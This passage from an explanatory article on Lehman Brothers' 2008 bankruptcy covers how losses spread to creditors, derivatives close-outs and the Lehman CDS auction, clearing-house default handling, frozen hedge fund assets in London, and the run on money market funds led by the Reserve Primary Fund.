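Helwege and Zhang then looked for chains of failures among 287 listed creditors of 90 troubled firms, which included AIG and the mortgage lender American Home Mortgage. Twenty-one of the creditors later failed or became distressed, on average more than 14 months after the firm that owed them money. Twelve of these had claims on Lehman, but none got into trouble in September 2008. Four did in early 2009, including Royal Bank of Scotland and the telecoms company Nortel, but the researchers attribute their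 troubles to other losses. Lehman itself was owed only about $84 million by American Home Mortgage, which failed in August 2007. The researchers found no case in which one bankruptcy caused a second that caused a third.

Government support after September 2008 may have saved some of Lehman's creditors, but Helwege and Zhang argue that their claims on Lehman were too small for them to have needed saving. That is convincing for direct losses on Lehman, though it doesn't show that the same creditors could have survived the rest of that autumn's crisis without support.

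#### How share prices reacted

A creditor's share price can show harm that falls well short of bankruptcy. But a share may fall on the day of a bankruptcy simply because the whole market is down. Helwege and Zhang dealt with this through an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return that its usual relationship to the market would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

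Here β is how strongly the share normally moves with the market, and α is its average return when the market doesn't move. The researchers estimated both from 200 trading days that ended 50 days before the event. Suppose the shares of a group of creditors have an α of zero and a β of 1.2. If the market falls 2%, the formula predicts they will fall 2.4%. If they actually fall 3.4%, their abnormal return is −1%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the total effect.

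Creditors' shares had an average abnormal return of −1.09% over the five days around a bankruptcy filing. Comparing creditors with their own industries instead of the whole market gave almost the same figure, so a general fall in the industry does not explain the loss. Creditors with larger claims lost more. Those with derivatives claims lost about another four percentage points, even after allowing for the size of the claim.

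Helwege and Zhang also measured the effect on competitors that were not creditors, to see whether bad news about one firm made investors doubt similar ones. Bankruptcy filings had no clear effect on the industry as a whole, but competitors in the same state lost 1.59%, slightly more than creditors did.

The effect was larger on the distressed firms' worst days, when the news was fresher. Competitors lost 1.15% on average on those days, and real estate competitors in the same state lost 4.48%. We can't tell from share prices alone how much of this was contagion. Investors may have feared that lenders would pull back from similar firms, which would be contagion, or they may have realised that those firms held the same bad assets, which would be common exposure.

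For Lehman, the study looked at six days of bad news in 2008, from the collapse of Bear Stearns in March to Lehman's own bankruptcy. Over the five days around each event, Lehman's creditors had an average abnormal return of −2.16%, about twice the figure for bankruptcies in general. The average was −3.87% for creditors whose claims were large relative to their equity.

AIG's creditors had more at stake. After the rescue, these banks and other firms received payments worth as much as 27% of their equity. Their shares had fallen about 13% more than expected in the five days around 15 September, but Lehman filed for bankruptcy on the 15th, so the fall can't be attributed to AIG alone.

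### Companies that disclosed their exposure

In the days after the bankruptcy, many companies told investors how much Lehman owed them, or that it owed them nothing. Zhang (2012), in *Financial Contagion and Lehman Brothers’ Bankruptcy*, compared both groups with firms that had claims on Lehman but did not disclose them at first. The share prices of firms that reported material exposure fell sharply relative to their industries, which is further evidence that direct losses mattered.

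An earlier paper, Zhang's *Financial Contagion Channels* (2010), examined how easily investors could trade the shares. Dealers buy shares for slightly less than they sell them for, and investors bear the cost of this gap, called the bid-ask spread. Dealers tend to widen it when they worry that the other party to a trade knows more than they do. *Financial Contagion Channels* found that firms with exposure to Lehman came under heavy selling pressure, and that each trade moved their share prices further than before. Trading costs also rose for firms that had announced they had no exposure, but selling pressure on those firms did not increase significantly. A journal version, Chakrabarty and Zhang's *Credit Contagion Channels*, appeared in 2012.

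The higher trading costs at unexposed firms could mean that investors doubted the announcements, or only that all trading became harder that month. The comparison is also less reliable because companies chose whether and when to disclose, and unexposed firms had good reason to do so quickly. The 2012 paper found that worries about contagion seemed to drive these choices more than fear of lawsuits or damage to reputation.

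### Repayment, years later

How much a creditor got back depended on which Lehman company owed the money. Each company's assets went first to its own creditors, and the parent, as shareholder, could collect only what remained.

| Lehman company | Repaid to unsecured creditors | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| US parent company | About 46.7% of senior claims by June 2025 | Case still open in 2026 |
| US broker-dealer | 41.3% | First payment in September 2014, liquidation ended in 2022 |
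| London subsidiary | In full | Administrators' final report in October 2025 |

The figure for the parent comes from ElevenFlo (2026), a site that follows bankruptcy cases. ElevenFlo's *Lehman reports $129.5 billion distributed after 32nd plan payment* (2026) records that another payment in April 2026 brought the total paid by the parent and its affiliates to $129.5 billion. Some of that money only moved between Lehman companies. When the total was $129.0 billion, Lehman Brothers Holdings (2022) reported that $96.0 billion had been paid on claims held by outsiders, including affiliates it no longer controlled.

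Unsecured creditors of Lehman's US brokerage waited six years for their first payment. SIPC (2014), the body that protects customers of failed US brokers, announced the $4.6 billion payment in August 2014, and it was about half of what the creditors eventually received. They had originally expected about 20 cents on the dollar and ended up with about 41, according to Fox Business' *After 14 years, Lehman Brothers' brokerage ends liquidation*. For Lehman's London business, PwC's *Joint Administrators’ combined progress and final report* (2025) describes payments to holders of preferred equity, who rank behind all the creditors.

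These recoveries were far higher than the 8.625% of face value set for the parent's bonds at the October 2008 auction. Part of the gap reflects the delay in payment. To an investor who wants a return of 10% a year, 46.7 cents paid in eight years is worth only about 22 cents today. The rest is probably because nobody knew much about Lehman's assets, and few investors had cash they were willing to risk on its bonds that month.

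A creditor could not use the eventual recovery to pay its bills in 2008. Suppose a firm has $60 million of equity and holds $100 million of Lehman bonds. At the auction price, it has lost $91 million and looks insolvent. If it can keep the bonds until it has recovered 46.7%, its loss is only about $53 million, which its equity was always enough to cover.

Until then the firm is waiting for money, like B in the chain of debts. If it had counted on Lehman's payments to repay $40 million of its own debt that week, it could borrow less than $9 million against its Lehman bonds, even from a lender willing to advance their full market price. A firm whose creditors can withdraw their money immediately might fail after a much smaller loss. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that held Lehman's debt, ultimately lost less than 1% of its value, but it failed because its investors rushed to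 withdraw their money.

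## Derivatives and client assets caught in the bankruptcy

Lehman's bondholders could do little after the bankruptcy except wait for a payment. Firms that had traded derivatives with Lehman had to act that Monday morning, because many had used the contracts to protect themselves against changes in interest rates, currencies or prices, and had lost that protection. A company that had swapped a floating interest rate for a fixed one, for example, needed another bank to take Lehman's place.

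*The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (Fleming and Sarkar, 2014) reports that Lehman had more than 900,000 derivatives trades outstanding under more than 6,000 contracts. The trades had a combined face value of about $35 trillion, roughly 5% of the world total. Face value greatly overstates what the two sides of a trade owe each other, because it is usually only the sum on which they calculate payments. If two firms swap a fixed rate of 4% for a floating rate of 3% on $100 million, only $1 million a year changes hands. Lehman's derivatives companies had a combined net worth of about $21 billion.

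On Sunday 14 September, the big dealers held a special trading session to cancel offsetting positions before Lehman failed. Few of them traded, and the session achieved little.

### Closing out a contract

Two firms that trade derivatives usually sign a master agreement, a standard contract that covers all the trades between them. If one firm defaults, the other can close out the trades in four steps:

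1. It terminates the trades. Some agreements end automatically on default, while others let the surviving firm choose whether and when to give notice.
2. It values each trade, mainly by what a replacement would cost.
3. It nets the values, so that gains on some trades cancel losses on others.
4. It subtracts any collateral it holds. If the failed firm still owes money, the survivor joins the unsecured creditors. If the survivor owes money, it pays the bankrupt estate.

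Suppose Lehman owes a fund $70 million on some trades and the fund owes Lehman $30 million on others. Lehman owes the fund a net $40 million. If the fund holds $25 million of Lehman's collateral, it keeps that and claims the remaining $15 million. Lehman's largest derivatives subsidiary had paid unsecured creditors about 31% of their claims by March 2014. At that rate, the fund gets another $4.7 million and loses about $10 million.

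Without netting, the fund would have to pay the full $30 million it owed and would recover only 31% of the $45 million that the collateral did not cover, losing about $31 million. Netting therefore protects a failed firm's trading partners, but partly at the expense of the firm's other creditors, who would otherwise have shared the fund's $30 million.

American bankruptcy law normally stops creditors from seizing assets or cancelling contracts once a firm has filed. Derivatives are exempt under rules known as "safe harbors". The parent company had guaranteed nearly all of Lehman's derivatives, so its filing on 15 September also counted as a default by subsidiaries that had not filed. The largest of them, Lehman Brothers Special Financing, did not file until 3 October.

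### Quick to end, slow to settle

Most trades ended within weeks, 733,000 of them by 13 November 2008, but agreeing on how much was owed took years. Fleming and Sarkar found that Lehman's estate had reached final settlement on only 6% of the contracts by July 2009, 46% by September 2010 and 84% by the end of 2012. About 1,000 contracts were still open more than four years after the bankruptcy.

Much of the delay came from step two. In a calm market, the bid-ask spread on a contract is narrow, so its replacement cost is close to its market value. In September 2008, spreads were wide. A contract worth $40 million at the midpoint might have cost $50 million to replace, and a firm that replaced it could reasonably claim the higher figure. But a firm that never bought a replacement could make the same claim, and the agreements gave the surviving firm considerable freedom in estimating the cost.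 Some agreements required quotes from three dealers, which were hard to get in the week of the bankruptcy.

The Japanese bank Nomura appeared to owe Lehman $484 million before their trades ended, but it then submitted a calculation showing that Lehman owed it $217 million. Lehman's estate attributed the difference of about $700 million to a change in Nomura's valuation method. The estate eventually offered the largest banks a common formula based on midpoint prices plus a charge for the length and risk of each contract. Thirty large counterparties from 13 financial groups had claimed $21.8 billion, of which the estate expected to allow $10.3 billion.

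Some of the other $11.5 billion was probably money that banks had spent on new hedges at bad prices, rather than inflated claims. Court records of allowed claims leave out such costs, so they understate what Lehman's failure cost its trading partners.

Timing also hurt some firms. Lehman filed early on Monday, but contracts that ended automatically were treated as having ended on Friday 12 September. The firms on the other side had therefore been unhedged all weekend without knowing it. Some had also sent Lehman routine payments on the Friday that they turned out not to owe.

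Collateral often gave less protection than expected. Dealers such as Lehman usually took a deposit, called initial margin, from hedge funds and other clients at the start of a trade, but did not give one in return. Lehman sometimes mixed its clients' collateral with its own assets or pledged it to others. Those clients had to file claims in the bankruptcy for their collateral as well as for their gains on the trades.

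Firms that owed Lehman money had no reason to terminate their derivatives contracts. Many left them open but stopped making payments, on the grounds that Lehman was in default, which let them wait for the market to move in their favour. The bankruptcy court pushed them to negotiate, and by June 2010 the estate had collected about $11.5 billion on its derivatives.

Accounts differ on how much value the rush to terminate derivatives contracts destroyed. Valukas's report includes an estimate that Lehman lost 70% of its $48 billion in derivatives receivables, which an orderly wind-down could have saved. Fleming and Sarkar also report the opposing view that the estate lost little in the end because the court later threw out many overstated claims.

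### Credit default swaps on Lehman itself

Firms that had sold CDS on Lehman owed money when it defaulted, even if they had never traded with it. In the weeks after the bankruptcy, a rumour spread that these payouts could reach $400 billion. Nobody outside the market knew who had sold the CDS, so lenders could not tell which borrowers owed large sums.

A CDS pays the difference between the face value of the failed firm's debt and what the debt is still worth. To find a single price for everyone, dealers took part in an auction of Lehman's bonds on 10 October. They submitted their orders electronically to two firms, Creditex and Markit, which ran the auction. Euromoney's *Protection sellers face high payouts in Lehman CDS auction* described how the initial orders to sell bonds exceeded the orders to buy by $4.92 billion, which put downward pressure on the price. DerivSource carried the result,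 a final price of 8.625 cents on the dollar. A firm that had sold protection on $10 million of Lehman debt therefore owed

$10 million × (1 − 0.08625) = $9.14 million

The amount the seller owed had grown since the bankruptcy. *Creditor Recovery in Lehman's Bankruptcy* (Denison, Fleming and Sarkar, 2019) found that on the day Lehman filed, its senior bonds traded at prices that implied a recovery of about 30%. At those prices, the seller would have owed $7 million.

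Most CDS trades were on record at the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), a company that settles trades for the American securities industry. Its records showed $72 billion of CDS on Lehman, according to Finextra's *DTCC closes out Lehman bankruptcy*. DTCC netted the amounts due, and on 21 October net sellers of protection paid net buyers about $5.2 billion.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rumoured payouts | $400 billion |
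| Face value of CDS on Lehman in DTCC's records | $72 billion |
| Payouts due at the auction price, before netting | About $66 billion |
| Payments after netting | About $5.2 billion |

The rumoured $400 billion was more than five times the value of the contracts on record, and this overestimate accounts for most of the gap between the rumour and the final payment. Netting then removed more than nine tenths of the recorded value, because dealers who sold protection had usually bought similar protection from someone else.

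DTCC first published its estimate of about $6 billion in October. DTCC's *Annual Report 2008* (2009) credits this disclosure with calming the markets. This claim is hard to check because governments announced large bank rescues in the same month. But the figures could not have calmed anyone in September, when the panic was at its worst, because DTCC had not yet released them.

The net figure also depended on every seller being able to pay. Naked Capitalism's *DTCC Claims Lehman Credit Default Swap Worries Overblown* (2008) made this objection shortly before the settlement date. Suppose a bank has sold protection on $15 billion of Lehman debt and bought protection on the same amount, so its net exposure is zero. If 15% of the protection it bought came from hedge funds that cannot pay, $2.25 billion of its hedge is worthless, and it loses about $2 billion at the auction price.

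Net exposure is therefore a good guide to the payments due when everyone honours their contracts, while gross exposure shows how much could go wrong when some do not. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that derivatives were not systemically important in the crisis, except at AIG, which had sold large amounts of CDS on other debts. The October settlement, in which the sellers paid, supports that view for CDS on Lehman. It is less relevant to the 900,000 trades with Lehman itself, where the harm came from lost hedges and years of disputes.

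### The swaps at the clearing house

Half of the world's interest-rate swaps between banks already went through SwapClear, a service of the London clearing house LCH.Clearnet. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both. Once it has accepted a swap between Lehman and another bank, each has a contract with the clearing house instead of with the other, so the other bank keeps its hedge if Lehman fails.

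After Lehman defaulted, the clearing house still owed payments to the surviving banks but no longer received any from Lehman. It needed to find new firms to take over Lehman's side of the trades before prices moved too far. Lehman's portfolio at SwapClear had a face value of $9 trillion and contained 66,390 trades in five currencies.

LCH.Clearnet declared Lehman in default at 9:15 on Monday morning. By 9:40, six traders on loan from member banks had begun to hedge the portfolio, according to de Terán (2008) in *Financial News*. They bought and sold new swaps to offset the main risks, so that a general move in interest rates would cause smaller losses. By 23 September they had removed about 90% of the risk. The clearing house then auctioned the hedged portfolios to its members, one currency at a time. LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved*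 (2008) dates the last auction to 3 October.

Lehman had deposited about $2 billion of initial margin, and handling its default used 35% of that, or around $700 million, according to CCP Global's *The Lehman Case*. No other member lost money. Moody's, quoted in a later LCH.Clearnet presentation, put the losses of Lehman's trading partners in the uncleared CDS market at hundreds of millions of dollars.

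DTCC's clearing subsidiaries closed out more than $500 billion of Lehman's trades in American securities, also without a loss to members. The trades included $329 billion of agreements to buy and sell mortgage bonds, which no clearing house had guaranteed. DTCC would normally have returned such trades to the original firms one at a time, but about 300 brokers joined a conference call and asked it to net them centrally. By the next day, DTCC had cut them to about $30 billion.

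Most of these accounts come from clearing houses and their trade body, which had an interest in presenting clearing as a success. The central facts are not in doubt, but the comparison with Lehman's other derivatives somewhat overstates the benefit of clearing. SwapClear handled standard contracts that many banks knew how to price and wanted to own, while Lehman's uncleared contracts included one-off deals that would have been hard to auction in three weeks under any system.

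LCH.Clearnet's work on Lehman's futures went less smoothly, because the London subsidiary had mixed some clients' positions with its own. The clearing house wanted to move the clients to other brokers, but it could not tell which positions were theirs. Lehman's traders did not answer their phones, and the first records the administrators delivered were a stack of coded printouts. De Terán reports that this caused a delay of about 36 hours while markets moved violently.

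A clearing house can also protect its members at the failed firm's expense. Lehman's American broker-dealer held futures at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), largely as hedges for swaps that the parent had guaranteed. When the parent failed, the swaps ended, leaving the futures as unhedged bets. The broker-dealer had not missed a payment, but the CME expected it to fail within days and made it transfer its positions in bulk to three other firms. Fleming and Sarkar put the loss at more than $1.2 billion.

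### Hedge funds locked out in London

Lehman ran most of its prime brokerage business from its London subsidiary, Lehman Brothers International (Europe). When administrators took over there, many hedge funds could no longer trade, withdraw their assets or move to another broker.

The reason was often rehypothecation, in which a broker uses its clients' securities as its own collateral or lends them to someone else. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of shares, using $40 million of its own money and $60 million borrowed from its prime broker. The broker holds the shares as security and pledges them to a bank to raise the $60 million. This makes the loan cheaper for the fund. But if the broker fails, the bank can keep or sell the shares. The fund no longer owns any particular shares, so it has only an unsecured claim on the broker for $40 million.

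Lehman had lent out about $22 billion of clients' securities when it failed, according to figures that Aragon and Strahan (2009) cite in *Hedge Funds as Liquidity Providers*. American brokers needed a client's written permission to do this. British rules were looser, which let brokers in London lend on better terms and exposed their clients to more risk.

One client, a medium-sized fund called Oak Group, had bet $22 million on some shares rising and $22 million on others falling, which left it with little exposure to a general fall in the market. It also kept $16 million in cash. Lehman held all of the fund's securities and cash, and had lent out the shares. Oak lost access to both on the same day, which ruined its strategy. Its manager said the fund would have gained about 6% over the next six weeks if it had been able to trade.

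Clients of the American broker-dealer fared much better. Barclays took over more than 72,000 of their accounts within weeks, helped by the Fed's overnight loans. It refused the prime brokerage accounts, but a court-appointed trustee moved most of these to other brokers. The American firm's customers eventually recovered everything. The London subsidiary had kept some of its clients' securities with the American firm, so those clients had to wait for the two firms to settle. By March 2013 the trustee had allotted about $9.2 billion to the London subsidiary's claims.

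British rules required brokers to hold clients' cash on trust in separate bank accounts, out of reach of the brokers' own creditors, but Lehman's London subsidiary had not done this for all the clients entitled to it. In February 2012, a majority of the UK Supreme Court decided that clients whose money Lehman had failed to set aside could share in the pool of money it had set aside for others.

Suppose the pool holds $100 million, all set aside for one group of clients. If a second group with claims of $100 million can share it, everyone gets 50 cents on the dollar, unless the administrators find more client money elsewhere. The decision protected clients against their broker's mistakes, but it meant that a client whose money was in the right account might not get all of it back from the pool. The litigation also delayed payments for more than three years, although the London subsidiary eventually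 repaid its ordinary creditors in full.

### Testing whether the freeze did the damage

Hedge funds were failing everywhere in late 2008, so to measure the effect of Lehman's bankruptcy, Aragon and Strahan compared its clients with funds that used other prime brokers. They had saved copies of a commercial hedge fund database at various dates, and the August 2008 copy showed which broker each fund had named just before the bankruptcy.

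Of the 77 funds that named Lehman as their broker, 45% disappeared from the database in 2008, compared with 32% of funds that named another broker. The gap amounts to about ten extra failures. Lehman's clients had also performed worse in 2007, with average returns of 6% against 12%, so they might have been more likely to fail anyway. Aragon and Strahan therefore adjusted for each fund's returns, size, investment style and the money flowing in or out, and estimated that Lehman's clients were about twice as likely to fail in 2008 as similar funds. They found no difference in earlier years.

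A fund counts as failed in this study if it stopped reporting returns. Earlier research suggested that more than 90% of funds that stop reporting have probably closed. That share may have been lower among Lehman's clients, because a fund with frozen assets might have stayed open but stopped reporting because it couldn't calculate a return. The true effect on failures could therefore be smaller than a doubling, though it is unlikely to be zero.

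The study then asked whether the freeze affected the shares that these funds held. Hedge funds often buy when others are in a hurry to sell, which makes shares easier to trade. If Lehman's clients could no longer do so, trading in their shares should have become more expensive. Aragon and Strahan compared the three months before the bankruptcy with the three months after it, using an equation of this form:

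trading cost after = α + β × trading cost before + γ × share of the company held by Lehman's clients + other factors

A positive γ means trading costs rose more for companies in which Lehman's clients held larger stakes. The other factors included company size, industry and the stakes of other investors, so a general rise in trading costs would not affect γ.

The study found that if Lehman's clients held 5% of a company, its bid-ask spread widened by about 4.5% more than that of a company in which they held nothing. This effect is small. The typical spread rose from 0.3% to 0.8% of the share price over the period, and an extra 4.5% would raise 0.8% to only about 0.84%. The effect was larger for shares that were already hard to trade. The study found no clear effect on the shares' returns.

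Trading costs rose less for shares held by other hedge funds and institutions, which suggests that such investors normally steadied the market and that Lehman's clients could not. The final version of the paper, *Hedge funds as liquidity providers* (Aragon and Strahan, 2012), reports that the effect lasted into early 2009. It finds nothing similar after JPMorgan rescued Bear Stearns in March 2008. Bear Stearns had also been a large prime broker, but it avoided bankruptcy and its clients kept access to their accounts. The comparison suggests that the freezing of assets caused the damage, more than the broker's weakness did.

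### What later rules changed

In 2009 the leaders of the G20 countries agreed to reform derivatives markets, and in 2010 the United States passed its main reform law, the Dodd–Frank Act. Regulators in the largest economies then required central clearing for many standard swaps. From 2016 they also phased in rules that generally require large firms trading uncleared derivatives to give each other initial margin, which must be held where the recipient cannot reuse it. These margin rules address the one-way deposits and mixed collateral that had hurt Lehman's clients.

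Dodd–Frank also allows the government to take over a large failing financial firm outside the ordinary bankruptcy courts. The firm's trading partners must then wait until the end of the next business day to terminate their contracts, which gives officials time to move the contracts to a solvent company. In 2017 American regulators made the largest banks write similar limits into their contracts. These also restrict a firm's right to terminate a contract just because its counterparty's parent has failed, as happened to Lehman's subsidiaries.

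A stay of about a day would help little if nobody is ready to take over the contracts. A failing firm could also still end up in ordinary bankruptcy. *Restructuring Failed Financial Firms in Bankruptcy* argues that Congress did not fix bankruptcy law, and that courts should be able to sell a large derivatives portfolio one product line at a time.

Central clearing is still spreading to new markets. In February 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission postponed its deadlines for clearing many trades in government bonds to the end of 2026, and for repos on those bonds to June 2027. Clearing makes losses less likely to spread between traders, but it increases the need for cash because clearing houses can demand more margin every day. A firm whose futures lose money must pay at once, even if it has an equal gain on a contract that pays out next year.

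Central clearing also concentrates risk in the clearing houses. If a failed member's margin and its contribution to a shared default fund do not cover the losses, the clearing house uses a limited amount of its own capital and then the other members' contributions. European rules require a clearing house to have enough resources to survive the default of the two members to which it has the largest exposures.

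Poce, Cimini and colleagues (2016), in *What do central counterparties default funds really cover?*, tested this standard on the bond business of CC&G, an Italian clearing house. They simulated the failure of its two most exposed members and let the losses spread through the members' loans to one another. Many more members defaulted early in the simulation, and the researchers concluded that a fund sized for two defaults might not be enough. CC&G's own fund, generally sized for four defaults, did cover the losses. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers had to estimate who had lent to whom, and some of them worked for CC&G.

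The largest banks belong to many clearing houses, so several clearing houses may have to deal with one bank's failure on the same day. Eight clearing houses around the world declared Lehman in default or suspended it on 15 September 2008, and four more did so the next day.

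## The run on money market funds

Unlike clearing houses, money market funds had no capital or insurance to absorb losses in 2008, yet investors considered their shares almost as safe as cash. *The Cross Section of Money Market Fund Risks and Financial Crises* (McCabe, 2010) puts the assets of American money market funds at $3.58 trillion just before Lehman's bankruptcy. Prime funds, which mainly buy the short-term debt of banks and other companies, held $2.18 trillion of this. Most of the rest was in government funds, which hold government debt and repos backed by it.

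The Reserve Primary Fund was a prime money market fund with $62.5 billion of assets. On 14 September 2008 it held Lehman debt with a face value of $785 million, or about 1.3% of its assets. Its investors asked to withdraw about $40 billion over the next two days, according to a federal court ruling in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Reserve Management Company, Inc.*

### The advantage of leaving first

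Most investment funds reprice their shares every day as the value of their holdings changes. Money market funds recorded their holdings at roughly what they had paid for them, and rounded the share price to the nearest cent. A fund whose shares were worth 99.6 cents could therefore keep paying $1 a share to investors who withdrew. If the value fell below 99.5 cents, the fund had to lower its price, which the industry calls "breaking the buck". Before 2008, only one fund had done so, a small one in 1994.

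An investor who leaves at $1 bears none of the fund's loss, so the remaining investors have to share all of it. Suppose a fund with assets of A loses L, and investors then withdraw R at $1 a share. Each remaining share is worth

1 − L / (A − R)

The table applies this to the Reserve Primary Fund. The last column is calculated as if the fund had paid all $40 billion of redemption requests at $1 a share, though it actually paid out about $10.7 billion.

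| Value of Lehman debt, per dollar | Share value if nobody has left | After $10.7 billion has left | After $40 billion has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 99.75 cents | 99.70 cents | 99.30 cents |
| 40 cents | 99.25 cents | 99.09 cents | 97.91 cents |
| Nothing | 98.74 cents | 98.48 cents | 96.51 cents |

On the morning of 15 September, the fund's trustees valued the Lehman debt at 80 cents on the dollar. At that valuation, the fund could have kept paying $1 a share until investors had withdrawn about $31 billion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later alleged that the managers had market data suggesting the debt was worth only 30 to 40 cents on the dollar and did not share it with the trustees. At those prices, the fund would already have broken the buck before anyone withdrew money.

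Even an investor who thought the fund was probably sound had good reason to leave. At an interest rate of 3% a year, $100 million earns about $8,000 a day. An investor with that much in the fund could lose $3.5 million by being among the last to leave if the Lehman debt was worthless. Withdrawing therefore made sense if the chance of that loss was more than about one in 400.

State Street, the bank that handled the fund's payments, stopped funding withdrawals at 10:10 on Monday morning. By Tuesday morning investors had asked for $24.6 billion. That afternoon the trustees wrote the Lehman debt down to zero, and the fund announced a share price of 97 cents. InvestmentNews' *Huge money market fund ‘breaks the buck’* reported that investors who had asked to leave before 3 p.m. would still get $1. The whole loss would fall on the investors who remained. ThinkAdvisor's *Original Money Market Fund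 Breaks the Buck* (2008) put the assets left in the fund at about $23 billion. Because the loss was spread over this smaller amount, the price fell to 97 cents instead of nearly 99.

Investors who had asked to leave early but had not yet been paid did not get the full dollar per share. In November 2009 the court ordered the fund to divide its remaining assets among all unpaid investors in proportion to their shares. They eventually lost less than 1%, partly because Lehman's debt turned out to be worth something, but the fund still had not paid out all its assets two years after the bankruptcy. The SEC also accused the managers of misleading investors by promising to cover any loss. It charged two executives, and a jury cleared both of fraud in 2012.

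### How the run reached other funds

About 12% of prime funds held Lehman debt. Most avoided breaking the buck because their sponsors, the firms that managed them, covered the losses. Sponsors had no duty to do so, but most had other business to protect and had always stepped in before. Kacperczyk and Schnabl count 28 such rescues in the week after the bankruptcy (*How Safe Are Money Market Funds?*). Cipriani, Holscher and colleagues (2013) used later data on losses to show how close many other funds had come to breaking the buck (*Twenty‑Eight Money Market Funds That Could Have Broken the Buck*).

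Reserve Management, which ran the Reserve Primary Fund, could not afford to rescue it. Its failure to do so made investors doubt that other sponsors would rescue their own funds. Withdrawals from prime funds had begun on the Monday and surged after the fund's announcement late on Tuesday.

Over the four weeks from 10 September, prime funds lost $450 billion, or 21% of their assets. Funds for institutions, such as companies and pension funds, lost $410 billion of this, about 30% of their assets. Funds for individual savers lost only 5%. Much of the money probably went to government funds, which grew by $334 billion in September.

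Estimates of institutional withdrawals in the first week vary. *Runs on Money Market Funds* (Schmidt, Timmermann and Wermers, 2014) puts withdrawals from prime funds at roughly $300 billion, including requests that the Reserve Primary Fund had not paid. Kacperczyk and Schnabl put withdrawals from money market funds as a whole at $172 billion. Their figure is probably lower because it excludes money that moved from prime funds to government funds.

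Many of the funds that lost money held little or no Lehman debt. McCabe describes two funds that reportedly had no exposure to Lehman or any other distressed borrower. One closed, and the other began giving departing investors securities instead of cash, because selling them quickly would have caused losses.

The run spread partly through contagion and partly because funds held similar investments. Rules limited how much a fund could lend to any one borrower, so most funds were well protected against a single default. But in 2006, more than 90% of the private and government-backed assets in large prime funds came from the financial industry, so fear about banks could affect all of these funds. The surge in withdrawals followed news about one fund, which suggests that contagion also played a part.

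### Who ran, and from which funds

Large investors may run because they understand the risks better, or because they own riskier funds. Schmidt and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing investors in the same fund. Many funds sell several classes of shares, with lower fees for investors who put in more money. All classes in a fund share the same assets and sponsor, so a difference in withdrawals between them must come from the investors.

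The researchers found that the largest investors withdrew most heavily. Share classes with annual fees below 0.15% lost about an extra 35% of their assets that week compared with higher-fee classes. Among classes with fees above 0.25%, the size of the fee made almost no difference. Withdrawals by individual savers were much smaller than those by institutions and peaked a day later, on 18 September.

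Daily data also showed that investors reacted to one another. Large investors withdrew more after smaller investors in the same fund withdrew, especially if the smaller ones owned much of the fund. We would expect this from the formula above, because withdrawals of a larger share of the assets matter more to the investors who remain. Some funds with comparatively safe holdings still faced a significant chance of losing a quarter of their assets in a day. *Runs on Money Market Mutual Funds* (Schmidt, Timmermann and Wermers, 2016), the final version of the paper, finds that the withdrawals fit a model in which investors have imperfect information and each has more reason to leave if others leave.

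The run hit some funds much harder than others. McCabe found that ten of 116 institutional prime funds lost more than half their assets in about four weeks, while 20 took in more money than they paid out. Losses were larger at funds that had offered higher yields before the crisis and at funds whose sponsors looked financially weaker.

Kacperczyk and Schnabl traced the higher yields to choices funds had made since August 2007, when worries about mortgages pushed up the interest rates on bank debt. Before then, the riskiest assets a fund could buy paid at most about 0.25 percentage points more than Treasury debt. The gap later reached 1.25 points, so a fund could raise its yield and attract investors by taking more risk. A fund whose yield was one standard deviation above average grew about 43% faster over a year.

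The Reserve Primary Fund and a similar fund run by Fidelity, a much larger asset manager, each had about $25 billion before August 2007. Over the following year, the Reserve fund raised its share of risky assets from zero to 60%. It bought its first Lehman paper after August 2007 and held $775 million of it by May 2008. Fidelity's fund barely changed its holdings. Kacperczyk and Schnabl attribute the difference to the sponsors' other businesses. A failed money market fund might have driven clients away from Fidelity's hundreds of other funds, whereas Reserve had almost no other business to lose.

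The same pattern held across the industry. Sponsors that depended more on money market funds took more risk, and their funds had larger withdrawals. A fund whose yield was one standard deviation higher lost about another 3.3% of its assets. These results suggest that investors withdrew partly because of real risks. But the size of the withdrawals from some safer funds is hard to explain unless investors also feared that others would withdraw first.

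### Borrowers who could not renew

A fund needs cash by the next morning to pay departing investors. Strahan and Tanyeri (2015), in *Once Burned, Twice Shy*, found 27 funds that had to sell assets because withdrawals exceeded incoming cash. The funds sold their safest and most liquid assets first because those fetched the best prices. This left the remaining investors with a riskier fund, which gave them another reason to leave.

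Commercial paper was much harder to sell. Buyers normally hold it until it matures and then buy new paper from the same borrower, so there was little second-hand trading. A fund could most easily reduce its holdings by letting old paper mature without replacing it, or by replacing it only with paper due in a few days. Commercial paper fell from 24.2% to 16.9% of money market funds' assets within a month.

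Shorter maturities strained even borrowers who could still find lenders. Suppose a company has $3 billion of commercial paper that falls due evenly over 30 days. It has to renew $100 million a day. If lenders will only lend overnight, it soon has to renew the full $3 billion every day. Its total debt has not changed, but a single day without buyers could now bankrupt it.

On 16 September the overnight rate on some lower-rated companies' commercial paper rose to 3.8 percentage points above the Fed's target interest rate. Wiggins and Metrick (2016) describe the market for longer-term paper as practically frozen. Kacperczyk and Schnabl (2010) found that total commercial paper outstanding fell from $1.76 trillion to $1.43 trillion within a month of the Reserve fund's announcement.

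Commercial paper issued by financial firms accounted for most of the fall, dropping from $806 billion on 10 September to $568 billion on 22 October. Banks lost a source of funding just as they were becoming reluctant to lend to each other. Some ordinary companies that could not sell commercial paper drew on their bank credit lines instead, which used up more of the banks' cash.

### The guarantee and the Fed's loans

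On Friday 19 September, three days after the Reserve fund broke the buck, the US Treasury offered to guarantee money already invested in money market funds, for a fee from each fund that joined. Investors no longer had a reason to withdraw before others, because those who withdrew later would still get $1 a share. Withdrawals slowed almost at once. The guarantee also moved the risk of loss on roughly $3 trillion of assets to the government.

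Funds still needed cash for investors who wanted to leave. On the same day, the Fed announced a programme with the unwieldy name of Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility, or AMLF. Asset-backed commercial paper is issued by shell companies, usually set up by banks, that hold loans or securities such as mortgage bonds. The programme worked in three steps:

1. A money market fund sold this paper to a bank at the value in the fund's accounts, so it did not have to record a loss.
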